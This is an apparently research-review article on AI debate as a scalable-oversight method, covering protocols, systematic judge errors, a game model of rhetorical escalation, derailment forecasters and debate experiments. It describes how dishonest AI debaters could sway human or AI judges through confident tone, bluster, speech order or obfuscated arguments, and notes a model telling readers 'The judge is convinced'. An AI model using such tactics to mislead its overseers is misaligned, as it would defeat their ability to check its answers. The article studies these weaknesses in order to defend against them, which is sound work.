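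Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, since the honest side might convince the judge that a mistake in its own proof would be much easier to find than the factors. They saw no similar solution in the physics debates, where the judge faces a long argument and two debaters who disagree about whether the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it. Their article is not about tone, but a confident tone seems especially likely to sway the judge when the dispute comes down to how sure each side is.

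The margins are also very small. The honest arguments they mapped out already had around 30 steps each, with less than half of each argument expanded. The largest disagreement over any final step was about 100 per cent against 96. To rule for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which they consider probably unreasonable. Bluster could therefore change the verdict by shifting the judge's confidence only slightly.

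They conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, overseers can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which contains problems with a short proof that a fast checker can verify using random numbers. MA is far below PSPACE and close to NP, where Alice makes one argument and no opponent replies.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

In the 2018 theory, the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater always needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. These protocols also work for systems that behave partly at random. The earlier method for checking a simulation failed on such systems because a dishonest debater could choose the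 random result at each step, so that every step looked plausible but the outcome was extremely unlikely.

This helps when the honest debater can do the relevant computation itself. Recursive debate, in which the debaters break a problem into smaller ones and pursue only one of them, could work for more problems. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later discussion of the doubly-efficient model, shows that natural ways of adding recursion bring back the obfuscated arguments.

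The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and no longer has to find the false one. For RSA-2048, he could give both dishonest steps a probability of 50%. Alice can't factor the number either, so she can't offer a better estimate, and her argument no longer wins just because nobody can find the flaw in it.

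The protocol assumes stability, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes as the requirement that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims leave the overall answer unchanged. If a question fails this requirement, the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead accepts a lower chance of catching wrong answers. Its protocol catches a wrong answer with probability ρ⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of levels in the breakdown and ρ measures how sensitive the answer is to changes in the subclaims. With ρ = 2 and five levels, that is one time in 32, so the overseer has to run many debates to catch a wrong answer reliably.

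All of these protocols ultimately depend on human judgement, which appears in the 2026 protocol as the "human-judgment oracle". In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a question in a single step, and the theory doesn't cover how it reaches the answer. The protocols change which questions reach the person, how many do, and how much work the debaters must do first, but not how the person answers. If people are more likely to believe a subclaim when it comes with an insult to anyone who doubts it, the oracle has that weakness too.

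The protocols do give debaters fewer opportunities for rhetoric. Alice has little room for it in the prime count, where she may send only numbers, and the same is true of an estimator whose moves are probabilities. But rhetoric is still possible when a person is the judge, because a person can judge a subclaim only if it is in words, which the prover chooses.

### Errors that do not average out

The safety case sketch shows what a developer would have to establish about the judge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is hypothetical and concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument relies on an imaginary process, M, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on each line. M would be infeasible to run, but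 debate is supposed to reach the same answers with far less computation. The case therefore holds only if M's answers are mostly true, which depends on the judges.

The sketch requires a limit on systematic error, both in the human judgements and in the model that simulates them. Judges can make random errors, because these should average out over training. The sketch's examples of systematic error involve claims that play on people's biases or emotions. A preference for confident or hostile speech is also a systematic error, because it favours whichever debater uses such speech, however many debates the developer runs.

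Developers could look for such errors in trial debates about mathematics, where they know the answers. But according to the sketch, judges who do well there may do worse on questions nobody can check, and it is hard to say how low the error has to be. In the sketch, the agent answers only questions about AI research, where emotional bias is probably less common. Even so, the sketch describes good human input as one of the most challenging parts of the case.

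A judge who is rarely wrong on ordinary questions can still often be wrong in debates. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving considers a judge who errs on at most a fraction ε of questions. That fraction depends on where the questions come from. If a judge gets only 10 of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, but trained debaters learn to steer every dispute to one of those ten, the judge will be wrong every time. Debaters could exploit hostile wording in the same way. Few of the questions that people normally answer contain insults, so a judge could handle insults badly and still have an excellent record.

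Irving and colleagues had seen a mild version of this in 2018. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing six pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59 per cent on random pixels to 89 per cent. Its errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies in the debates clustered on 8s and 9s. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

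Irving's proposed defence lets Bob veto some of the judge's answers. Before the debate, Bob fixes a rule for which answers to reject, covering at most a fraction ε of questions, and he may replace the rejected answers with whatever he likes. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win only if her argument survives errors on any such set of questions. An argument that depends on one emotional point would fail, but a good argument might fail too. A commenter on the article pointed out that the answers relevant to a single question can be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob might be able to veto all of them.

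Another remedy is to use more judges. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. In the abstract of the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) warns that juries can amplify a bias that the jurors share, though they help when the jurors' errors are fairly unrelated.

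If three independent jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right 78 per cent of the time. If a rhetorical trick lowers each juror's accuracy to 40 per cent, the majority is right only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than one of those misled jurors deciding alone.

Correlated errors also make extra jurors less useful. If each of K jurors errs with probability p and the correlation between any two jurors' errors is ρ (no relation to the ρ above), the variance of the jury's error, by a formula in *SLMJury* (2026), scales as

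p(1 − p)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

With p = 0.3, the variance is 0.21 for one juror. With nine jurors, it falls to 0.02 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.12 if their errors are correlated with ρ = 0.5. In tests with AI judges, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that the size of a jury matters less than whether its members make the same mistakes. If most people trust a confident speaker, jurors would share that mistake.

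### An illustrative model of escalation

A small model shows what a taste for rhetoric would do to the debaters' incentives. Its numbers are invented. One side is honest, the other is not, and the honest side wins with probability

σ(e + r)

where σ again turns log-odds into a probability, e is the weight of the evidence in the honest side's favour, and r is its net rhetorical bonus. Let e be 1, and let a side that escalates alone gain a bonus of 0.35, so that r is 0.35 if only the honest side escalates and −0.35 if only its opponent does. If both escalate, the bonuses cancel, but the shouting crowds out some of the evidence and e falls to 0.8. These are the honest side's chances of winning:

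| | Opponent stays plain | Opponent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side stays plain | 73% | 66% |
| Honest side escalates | 79% | 69% |

If the evidence is evenly balanced, a bonus of 0.35 would give the louder side a 59 per cent chance of winning. An effect of that size is plausible, since about 62 per cent of the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment chose the side with the rhetorical advantage.

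The honest side wins more often by escalating, whether its opponent argues plainly (79 per cent versus 73) or escalates too (69 versus 66). The opponent also gains by escalating, because doing so lowers the honest side's win rate in both rows of the table. Escalation is therefore a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. Training that rewards wins should push debaters towards it. In training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a model that argued unopposed began assuring its readers that "The judge is convinced".

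When both debaters escalate, the overseer gets 31 wrong verdicts in 100 instead of 27. A debate is a constant-sum game, so the honest side loses four percentage points and its opponent gains them. If the developer assigns the sides at random, each debater wins half of its debates either way, so neither would gain from a truce. The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that in the dilemma both players end up worse off when each follows their own interest.

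How bad this gets depends on the size of the bonus, b, compared with the evidence lost when both sides escalate, c. For any positive bonus the dishonest side escalates. The honest side replies in kind only if c is smaller than b, and otherwise does better to stay plain and absorb the disadvantage. Either way, it ends up winning with probability

σ(e − min(b, c))

Two shouting debaters would give the same 73 per cent as two calm ones if there were no crowding out. When crowding out is severe, only the dishonest side shouts, and the figure is 66 per cent.

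With strong enough evidence, the honest debater should ignore insults rather than reply in kind. If mutual escalation always destroys a fifth of the evidence, as it does in the table, replying in kind helps the honest debater only while e is below 1.75, which corresponds to winning 85 per cent of calm debates. Above that, the liar still gains by escalating, but not much. At e = 4, escalation raises the liar's chance of winning from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent.

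If the judge holds escalation against the speaker, b is negative and both debaters do best to argue plainly. This could happen, since people don't always reason worse when a debate turns nasty. Irving and colleagues cite a study in which strong negative emotions made people less likely to judge arguments by their prior beliefs.

Even a judge who ignores rhetoric may not be enough. Suppose that b is zero and the honest side never answers the opponent's taunts, but they distract it and it presents less of its evidence, so e drops to 0.8. The honest side then wins 69 per cent of the time instead of 73. Goading would reduce the opponent's chances only if the judge penalised it by more than the 0.2 of evidence that the honest side loses.

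The overseer could instead penalise debaters for escalating, by deducting something from a reward that is otherwise 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the original game, escalating against an opponent who doesn't escalate raises the dishonest side's chance of winning by 7.4 percentage points, but replying in kind raises the honest side's chance by only 3.3. A penalty of 0.05 would therefore stop only the honest side from escalating, and its chance of winning would drop from 69 per cent to 66. A penalty above 0.074 would stop both sides and return the honest side's chance to 73 per cent, as long as the overseer can recognise escalation reliably enough to penalise it.

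## What studies of online arguments show about predicting personal attacks

An overseer has to recognise escalation before penalising it. The closest existing research is on online forums, where computer scientists try to predict which civil conversations will end in a personal attack, a turn they call derailment. Their forecasting programs read a conversation one comment at a time and raise an alarm when an attack looks likely. The best ones are right about 70 per cent of the time on test data in which half the conversations derail. Some of the warning signs they rely on are things a good debater has to do.

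### The task and the data

After comment number k, the forecaster estimates

P(attack later | comments 1 to k)

and raises an alarm if the estimate is above a threshold. It doesn't know how long the conversation will last, so each time it has to choose between warning on thin evidence and waiting for another comment, which may be the attack itself. A single alarm at any point counts as a prediction that the conversation will derail. A civil conversation that looks tense for one comment therefore counts as a false alarm, even if everyone calms down afterwards.

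The task comes from *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which used Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Only about 1 per cent of comments there are antisocial, so the researchers used a toxicity classifier to find candidates among roughly 50 million conversations. Three crowdworkers read each candidate, and the researchers kept the 14 per cent that all three agreed ended in a personal attack. They also removed conversations that were rude before the attack. The attacker had to be one of the two people in the opening exchange, which excluded strangers who joined later to insult someone.

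The researchers paired each derailing conversation with a civil one from the same talk page, as close in time as possible. Otherwise a program could score well just by learning that arguments about politics and religion turn nasty more often than most. This left 1,270 conversations, half of them civil, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) expanded the Wikipedia data to 4,188 conversations and added a second dataset from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. ChangeMyView is closer to AI debate than Wikipedia is, because people go there to argue. A ChangeMyView conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for being "rude or hostile to other users". The researchers again paired each derailed conversation with a civil one, this time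 from the same post.

Nobody checked that the earlier comments on ChangeMyView were civil, though. In *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) ran a toxicity detector over both datasets and found toxic language before the final comment in 31.9 per cent of the ChangeMyView conversations and 0.1 per cent of the Wikipedia ones. In some of its successful forecasts on ChangeMyView, the program may therefore have detected hostility that had already started.

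### Early signs of an attack

In the 2018 Wikipedia data, conversations derailed more often if the first comment asked a direct question, such as "Why's there no mention of it?", or began a sentence with "you". They stayed civil more often if the first comment contained a greeting. Zhang and colleagues also linked thanks to civility and disputes about facts to derailment, but neither result is statistically significant after correcting for testing many features at once.

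When the future attacker spoke first, the person who replied showed these signs too, using "you" more than repliers in civil conversations did. Goading could explain this, but the study can't show what caused it, and the two editors may have disagreed more strongly from the start.

The first two comments in an online conversation give real but weak signs of whether it will derail into personal attacks. Given only those comments from two conversations, one of which later derailed, a simple statistical model picked the right one 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Volunteers who read the same comments were right 72 per cent of the time.

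In *Before Name-calling* (2018), Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues looked at ChangeMyView comments that came just before ad hominem attacks. They trained a neural network on sets of three consecutive comments, some followed by an attack and others by a comment that changed the original poster's mind. The network told the two apart 72 per cent of the time. The researchers then checked which words it weighted most heavily.

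Many of the likely triggers on the researchers' list were hostile, such as swearing, sarcasm and words in capitals. But the list also includes accusing someone of a fallacy, saying that they have misread an argument, and pointing out missing evidence. Its examples include "You haven't presented any evidence or argument" and one that begins "Please provide statistics".

Habernal and colleagues write that all of these triggers should be easy to avoid. That may be true on a forum, but in AI debate it is the critic's job to point out missing evidence. The judge needs a debater to ask which "serious number theorists" think 2047 is prime, and to point out that the other side has not answered the multiplication. The list is tentative, since it comes from the researchers' reading of the network's weights and doesn't show that any of these moves provokes an attack.

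Most attacks on ChangeMyView could not happen in the same way in an AI debate. About 66 per cent of the attackers had not written in the thread before, and an AI debate has no bystanders who could join in. People also answered only 15 per cent of attacks with another attack, and in almost half of the threads with a single attack, it was the last comment. Moderators may have ended some fights early by deleting comments, but many people probably left, which an AI debater can't do without losing.

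### How CRAFT follows a conversation

A forecaster that uses only the first two comments misses tension that builds later. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil give the example of two Wikipedia editors arguing over whether a Belgian political crisis began in 2007 or 2010. None of the first six comments is openly offensive, but one editor keeps asking for sources and the other keeps giving dismissive answers.

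Their model, CRAFT, has two layers. The first goes through a comment word by word and updates a list of numbers, h, that summarises the comment so far:

hₘ = f(hₘ₋₁, wₘ)

where wₘ is the m-th word and f is a function that the model learns. Call the finished summary of the n-th comment cₙ. The second layer, which has its own function g, does for comments what the first does for words:

sₙ = g(sₙ₋₁, cₙ)

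The result, sₙ, depends on all the comments so far and their order. A classifier turns sₙ into a probability that the conversation will derail.

A few thousand labelled conversations are too few to train such a model from scratch. So the researchers first trained it to write the next comment in a million other Wikipedia conversations, or 600,000 from ChangeMyView, and then trained it to forecast attacks. Without the first stage, the model did no better than guessing.

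CRAFT's forecasts were correct for 66.5 per cent of the Wikipedia conversations and 63.4 per cent of the ChangeMyView ones. When it correctly forecast an attack, its first alarm came an average of three comments before the attack on Wikipedia and four on ChangeMyView. To test whether it used the order of comments, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil shuffled the comments before the one that set off the alarm. The forecast changed in about a fifth of the Wikipedia cases and 12 per cent of the ChangeMyView ones. Most alarms therefore didn't depend on the order of the earlier comments, which is a drawback for detecting escalation, where each turn goes further than the last.

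Models that warn earlier tend to be less accurate. CRAFT is trained on conversations that stop just before the attack, so it learns to spot attacks that are about to happen. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard trained a different language model on both conversations like these and shorter excerpts. On Wikipedia, the share of correct forecasts that came only at the last possible moment fell from 17.5 to 7.5 per cent, with little loss of accuracy. On ChangeMyView, accuracy dropped to 56.5 per cent, which they attributed to the noisier labels.

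### How good the forecasters are now

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on an enlarged ChangeMyView dataset of 19,578 conversations. The table shows seven of these models. The last four are large language models that the researchers fine-tuned for the task.

| Model | Accuracy | Attacks forecast | Civil conversations with a false alarm | Average warning, in comments | Recovery score |
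|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 4.0 | +1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Phi4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 | +2.0 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |

The recovery score measures whether a model withdraws its alarms correctly. A recovery occurs when a model raises an alarm but no longer predicts an attack by the last comment it is given. It is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if an attack follows. The score is the percentage of all conversations with a correct recovery minus the percentage with an incorrect one. For Mistral, that is 8.1 − 5.2 = 2.9. CRAFT scores highest, but it also raises more false alarms, so it has more of them to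 withdraw.

Tran and colleagues also tested versions of the best models that could not use the earlier comments. Accuracy fell by no more than 2.5 percentage points, but the recovery score fell by about six and became negative. So the models' predictions depend mostly on how tense the latest comment is, and earlier comments mainly help them detect when people have calmed down.

None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, and today's leading systems might do better. But the much larger GPT-4o, given four worked examples, was right only 65.1 per cent of the time on the Wikipedia data. It predicted that 73.6 per cent of the conversations would derail, though only half did.

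### Looking ahead to possible replies

The GPT-4o result comes from *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, by Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025). They used a fine-tuned language model to write five possible continuations of a conversation, used a classifier to judge whether each one derailed, and took the majority verdict as the prediction. This method was right 71.4 per cent of the time on the Wikipedia data and 93.8 per cent on the ChangeMyView data from Habernal and colleagues.

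The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the civil conversations in that dataset all end with somebody changing their mind, so the program only has to tell a successful persuasion from a fight. Even a small classifier that generated no continuations got 84.2 per cent. The model in these tests also saw everything up to the final comment, which requires knowing when the conversation will end. When it saw only the start of Wikipedia conversations, the best result was 56.4 per cent with two comments and 64.9 per cent with four.

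Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, use simulated replies to decide whether to delay an alarm. They first had nine volunteers play the forecasting task as a game that revealed one comment at a time. By the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as Gemma2. They raised false alarms in only 15.6 per cent of civil conversations, compared with 36.2 per cent for the model on the same sample, but they also caught fewer attacks (55.6 per cent).

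On average, the volunteers raised the alarm at moments the model rated as less tense than those that triggered its own alarms. But they seemed to be able to tell when tension would pass. By the model's estimates, tension fell right after 61 per cent of its alarms and only 24 per cent of theirs.

To imitate this, Kim and colleagues have a language model write ten possible next comments whenever Gemma2 is about to raise an alarm. If more than seven of them would bring Gemma2's estimate back below the threshold, the system waits for the real next comment. On ChangeMyView, the share of civil conversations that set off false alarms fell from 34.3 to 26.7 per cent, but the share of attacks forecast also fell, from 76.1 to 68.4 per cent. Overall accuracy stayed at 70.9 per cent.

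A higher threshold could have produced much of this change. Without the simulations, Gemma2 still catches 66.8 per cent of the attacks when its threshold is set to give the same 26.7 per cent false alarm rate, so the simulations added 1.6 percentage points. On Wikipedia, where conversations stay civil until the attack and so have little to recover from, a well-chosen threshold did better than the simulations.

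### Technical arguments on GitHub

AI debates about mathematics or code may resemble programmers' discussions of software problems on GitHub more than arguments on ChangeMyView. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) studied 159 GitHub threads that derailed and 207 that did not. They marked the comments where each discussion turned negative, and the first toxic comment typically came three comments after the first of these. The most common triggers were software that didn't work and technical disagreements.

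As on Wikipedia, comments at these turning points contained "you" and question words more often than ordinary comments. They were also more likely to contain words of reasoning, such as "because" and "since" (70.4 per cent did, against 61.4 per cent of ordinary comments). The difference is small, but it means that giving reasons was a weak warning sign.

Their forecaster uses a language model to summarise how the participants are treating each other. The model is told to leave out all technical claims. It then estimates the chance of derailment from the summary alone. With the best of four thresholds, it caught 86.2 per cent of the toxic threads, and 94.5 per cent of its alarms were correct. However, Imran and colleagues had excluded 34 threads in which the toxicity came without warning. On an older set of 308 threads, 65 of them toxic, the method caught 84.6 per cent of the toxic threads,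 and 75.3 per cent of its alarms were correct. It raised 18 false alarms in the 243 civil threads, or about 7 per cent.

This false alarm rate is much lower than those on ChangeMyView, partly because the method makes only one forecast per thread. It therefore has fewer chances to be wrong than a forecaster that makes a new forecast after every comment. Many civil GitHub threads also probably contain no argument.

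### If one debate in twenty derailed

In most of these tests, about half of the conversations derail. In practice derailment is much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. If a share π of conversations derail, and the forecaster catches a share r of those and raises false alarms in a share f of the rest, then the share of its alarms that are right is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose an overseer runs 1,000 AI debates and 5 per cent of them derail, a figure invented here because nobody knows the real one. Gemma2 would flag 76.1 per cent of the 50 derailing debates, or 38. It would also raise false alarms in 34.2 per cent of the other 950, or 325. About one in ten of its 363 alarms would be right. The table gives the same calculation for the other published rates.

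| Forecaster | Derailing debates caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | 38 | 325 | 10% |
| Gemma2 9B with simulated replies | 34 | 254 | 12% |
| Volunteers, second round | 28 | 148 | 16% |
| GitHub method, older threads | 42 | 70 | 38% |

Gemma2 would be right about 66 per cent of the debates, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 95 per cent. For half of Gemma2's alarms to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 34 to 4 per cent with no increase in missed attacks. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge that this problem is not visible in balanced data and suggest a stricter threshold for real use, which would also catch fewer attacks.

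The share of AI debates that derail could be well below 5 per cent. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan had to fine-tune their language model partly because such models rarely write offensive comments without it, although prompts can make some models hostile. If 1 per cent of debates derailed, about 2 per cent of Gemma2's alarms would be correct.

### What a forecaster would catch in an AI debate

A forecaster would probably flag the taunt about the calculator, because it is a direct question addressed to "you". It might also detect when two debaters start trading accusations and shift into what Walton calls an eristic dialogue. It is therefore better suited to detecting attempts to unsettle the opponent than rhetoric that sways the judge.

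Even then, the forecaster would miss the most damaging result. If an opponent who has found 23 × 89 apologises and withdraws it, the conversation becomes calmer, so the forecaster's estimate would probably fall just as the debate went wrong. Kim and colleagues found that after their system held back an alarm, replies tended to use softer phrases such as "would argue that". This is good news on a forum, but a debater who replies more softly may be giving up a correct point.

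Polite escalation would be just as hard to catch. "Thanks for raising this, but I think number theorists generally regard 2047 as prime" contains thanks, a hedge and a false appeal to authority. Neither Zhang and colleagues in 2018 nor Habernal and colleagues list appeals to authority among their warning signs. A debater who goes from "prime" to "undeniably prime" is also escalating without attacking anybody. The GitHub study found slightly more words of emphasis, such as "actually" and "really", at turning points, so a forecaster might detect some of this escalation.

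The forecasters learn to predict insults, but a rude message can still give a correct answer. The GitHub method's summary of "It's 23 × 89, you idiot" would keep the insult and leave out the multiplication. None of these studies measured whether the side with the better evidence did worse once a conversation had derailed. On ChangeMyView, people can record that they changed their minds, but not whether they were right to. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard point out that personal attacks are only one way a conversation can derail and that researchers have yet to explore the others.

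False alarms would probably be more common in AI debate than on forums, because each side has to challenge the other in every turn. They would also tend to penalize the debater who asks more questions and points out more gaps in the evidence, often the honest one. There is also little time for a warning, because a three-round debate has only six speeches, and on Wikipedia the forecasts were close to guesswork after two comments and still weak after four.

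All the forecasters were trained on conversations between people, mostly in English and in a few communities with their own ideas of what counts as rude. Kim and colleagues warn that using the forecasters elsewhere would require careful adaptation and validation. None of these research groups tested its forecaster on debates between AI systems. To test whether the alarms are useful there, researchers would need debates with known answers, so they could check whether judges are wrong more often in debates that set off an alarm.

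## Experiments on whether debate helps judges find the truth

Several research groups have run debates on questions with known answers. The debaters argued to win, but the researchers did not plant insults or empty appeals to authority. People usually judged more accurately after reading a debate than after hearing one side. Debate made AI judges more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. Most of these experiments recorded who won but not why, so they provide more evidence about whether debate works than about whether it resists rhetoric.

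### What more persuasive debaters do to accuracy

Michael and colleagues ran their 2023 short-story debates with people from New York University's debate team. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters and also let them use checked quotations from the story. People who judged these debates were right up to 88 per cent of the time. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but in consultancy it became less accurate as the consultant got better at persuading. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* cautions that the AI judge in that comparison believed the lone consultant about 90 per cent of the time, which made it unusually easy to exploit.

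The debate result sounds like good news about rhetoric, but persuasiveness here just means how often a debater wins. When the experimenter assigns the sides, the judge is right exactly when the debater with the correct answer wins. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the chance of that is

1 / (1 + 10^((W − C)/400))

where C is the rating of the debater with the correct answer and W is the rating of its opponent. With ratings of 1,100 and 1,000, the judge is right 64 per cent of the time. Suppose both debaters learn to bluster and gain 200 points each. The judge is still right 64 per cent of the time, because only the gap matters. If the debater with the correct answer also finds better quotations and gains another 100 points, accuracy rises to 76 per cent. Anyone looking at the results would see persuasiveness and accuracy rise together, although most of the extra persuasiveness was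 bluster.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant was assigned a side, but it was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Every debater won more often when arguing for the correct answer than the wrong one, but on these tasks that advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive. When a consultant chose its own side, the judge believed it about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. The judge was much better at rejecting the wrong answers when an opposing debater argued against them.

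### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played both debaters and could cite scientific sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, giving a verdict before and after each one.

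| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven percentage points. Its advantage over consultancy looks much bigger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points), but neither the 5-point advantage nor the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

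In consultancies, where nobody answers the consultant, false arguments often persuaded judges, though true ones did so more often. Of the judges who started with the right answer, 51 per cent abandoned it when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Of those who started with the wrong answer, 75 per cent switched when the consultant argued for the right one. In debates, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it only 12 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on how confident they had been, compared with 27 to 41 per cent across all consultancies.

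Judges also assessed their own reliability better after debates than after consultancies, where they heard from only one consultant. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancies.

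This is the only one of these experiments in which the researchers classified the debaters' methods of persuasion. Two language models rated each transcript, and in both sets of ratings the debaters cited conflicting evidence in 67 per cent of cases. They rarely tried to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories. The strategies the researchers name do not include insults, growing certainty or appeals to authority, but the debaters appear to have been fairly civil. The experiment is therefore a better test of debaters who mostly argue from evidence than of a debate that has turned into a quarrel, which it tests poorly.

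Carro, Mester and colleagues gave the debaters more licence in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They told two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and never to concede. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 participants each took part in one session and were told not to look anything up.

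In one debate, the truthful side argued that the United States had restricted an existing market when it banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and pointed to Concorde. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who has heard of Concorde will see that this is wrong, but anyone else must choose between two confident accounts with no quotations or sources to check.

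Of the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the question it addressed, 38 (41.3 per cent) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6 per cent) afterwards. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39, while the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group happened to start below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Also, 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. But two more groups read debates before discussing them with other judges, and including their answers from before the discussion strengthens the result. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people were right before the debate and 190 were right after it, an increase from 48 to 59 per cent. Of the 83 who changed their answers, 58 changed to the right one.

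So people moved towards the truth even though the prompt invited both debaters to use rhetoric. Since both debaters had the same invitation and came from the same model, the effects of their rhetoric may have cancelled out, as in the Elo example.

### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models. The table shows how often each model was right when the researchers had not told it what to believe.

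| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these judges probably learned many of the facts in training. When a judge can already answer a question correctly, a debate adds little information but can still lead the judge to a wrong answer.

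The order of the speeches also swayed the smallest models. The researchers showed them every debate twice, once with the truthful side first and once with it second. Gemma was right 67.7 per cent of the time when the truthful side came first and 27.3 per cent when it came second, so it picked whichever side came first about 70 per cent of the time. Llama did the same. If order can change a judge's verdicts that much, a confident tone might too, although the researchers did not test tone. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order in a similar test.

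Rahman and colleagues got better results with AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time after debates, about as often as people were. Its accuracy rose to 77.3 per cent when the prompt gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human participants. When the debaters also knew those details and could tailor their arguments to the judge, accuracy was 78.5 per cent. Tailoring did not visibly reduce accuracy, but again both sides could do it. If only one debater had known those details, that debater might have gained more from them.

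### Verifying a claim or summarising testimony

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so they could in principle check everything. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. One model proposed an answer, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged. For comparison, the judge also read the proposer's defense of the answer with no critic involved.

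The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally. They also had Claude Opus read some transcripts and mark whether the judge had done its own checking, for instance by tracing what a program does with a particular input. The last three columns show how often the judge checked when its verdict was correct.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked, no critic | Checked, full debate | Checked, critic's opening only |
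|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
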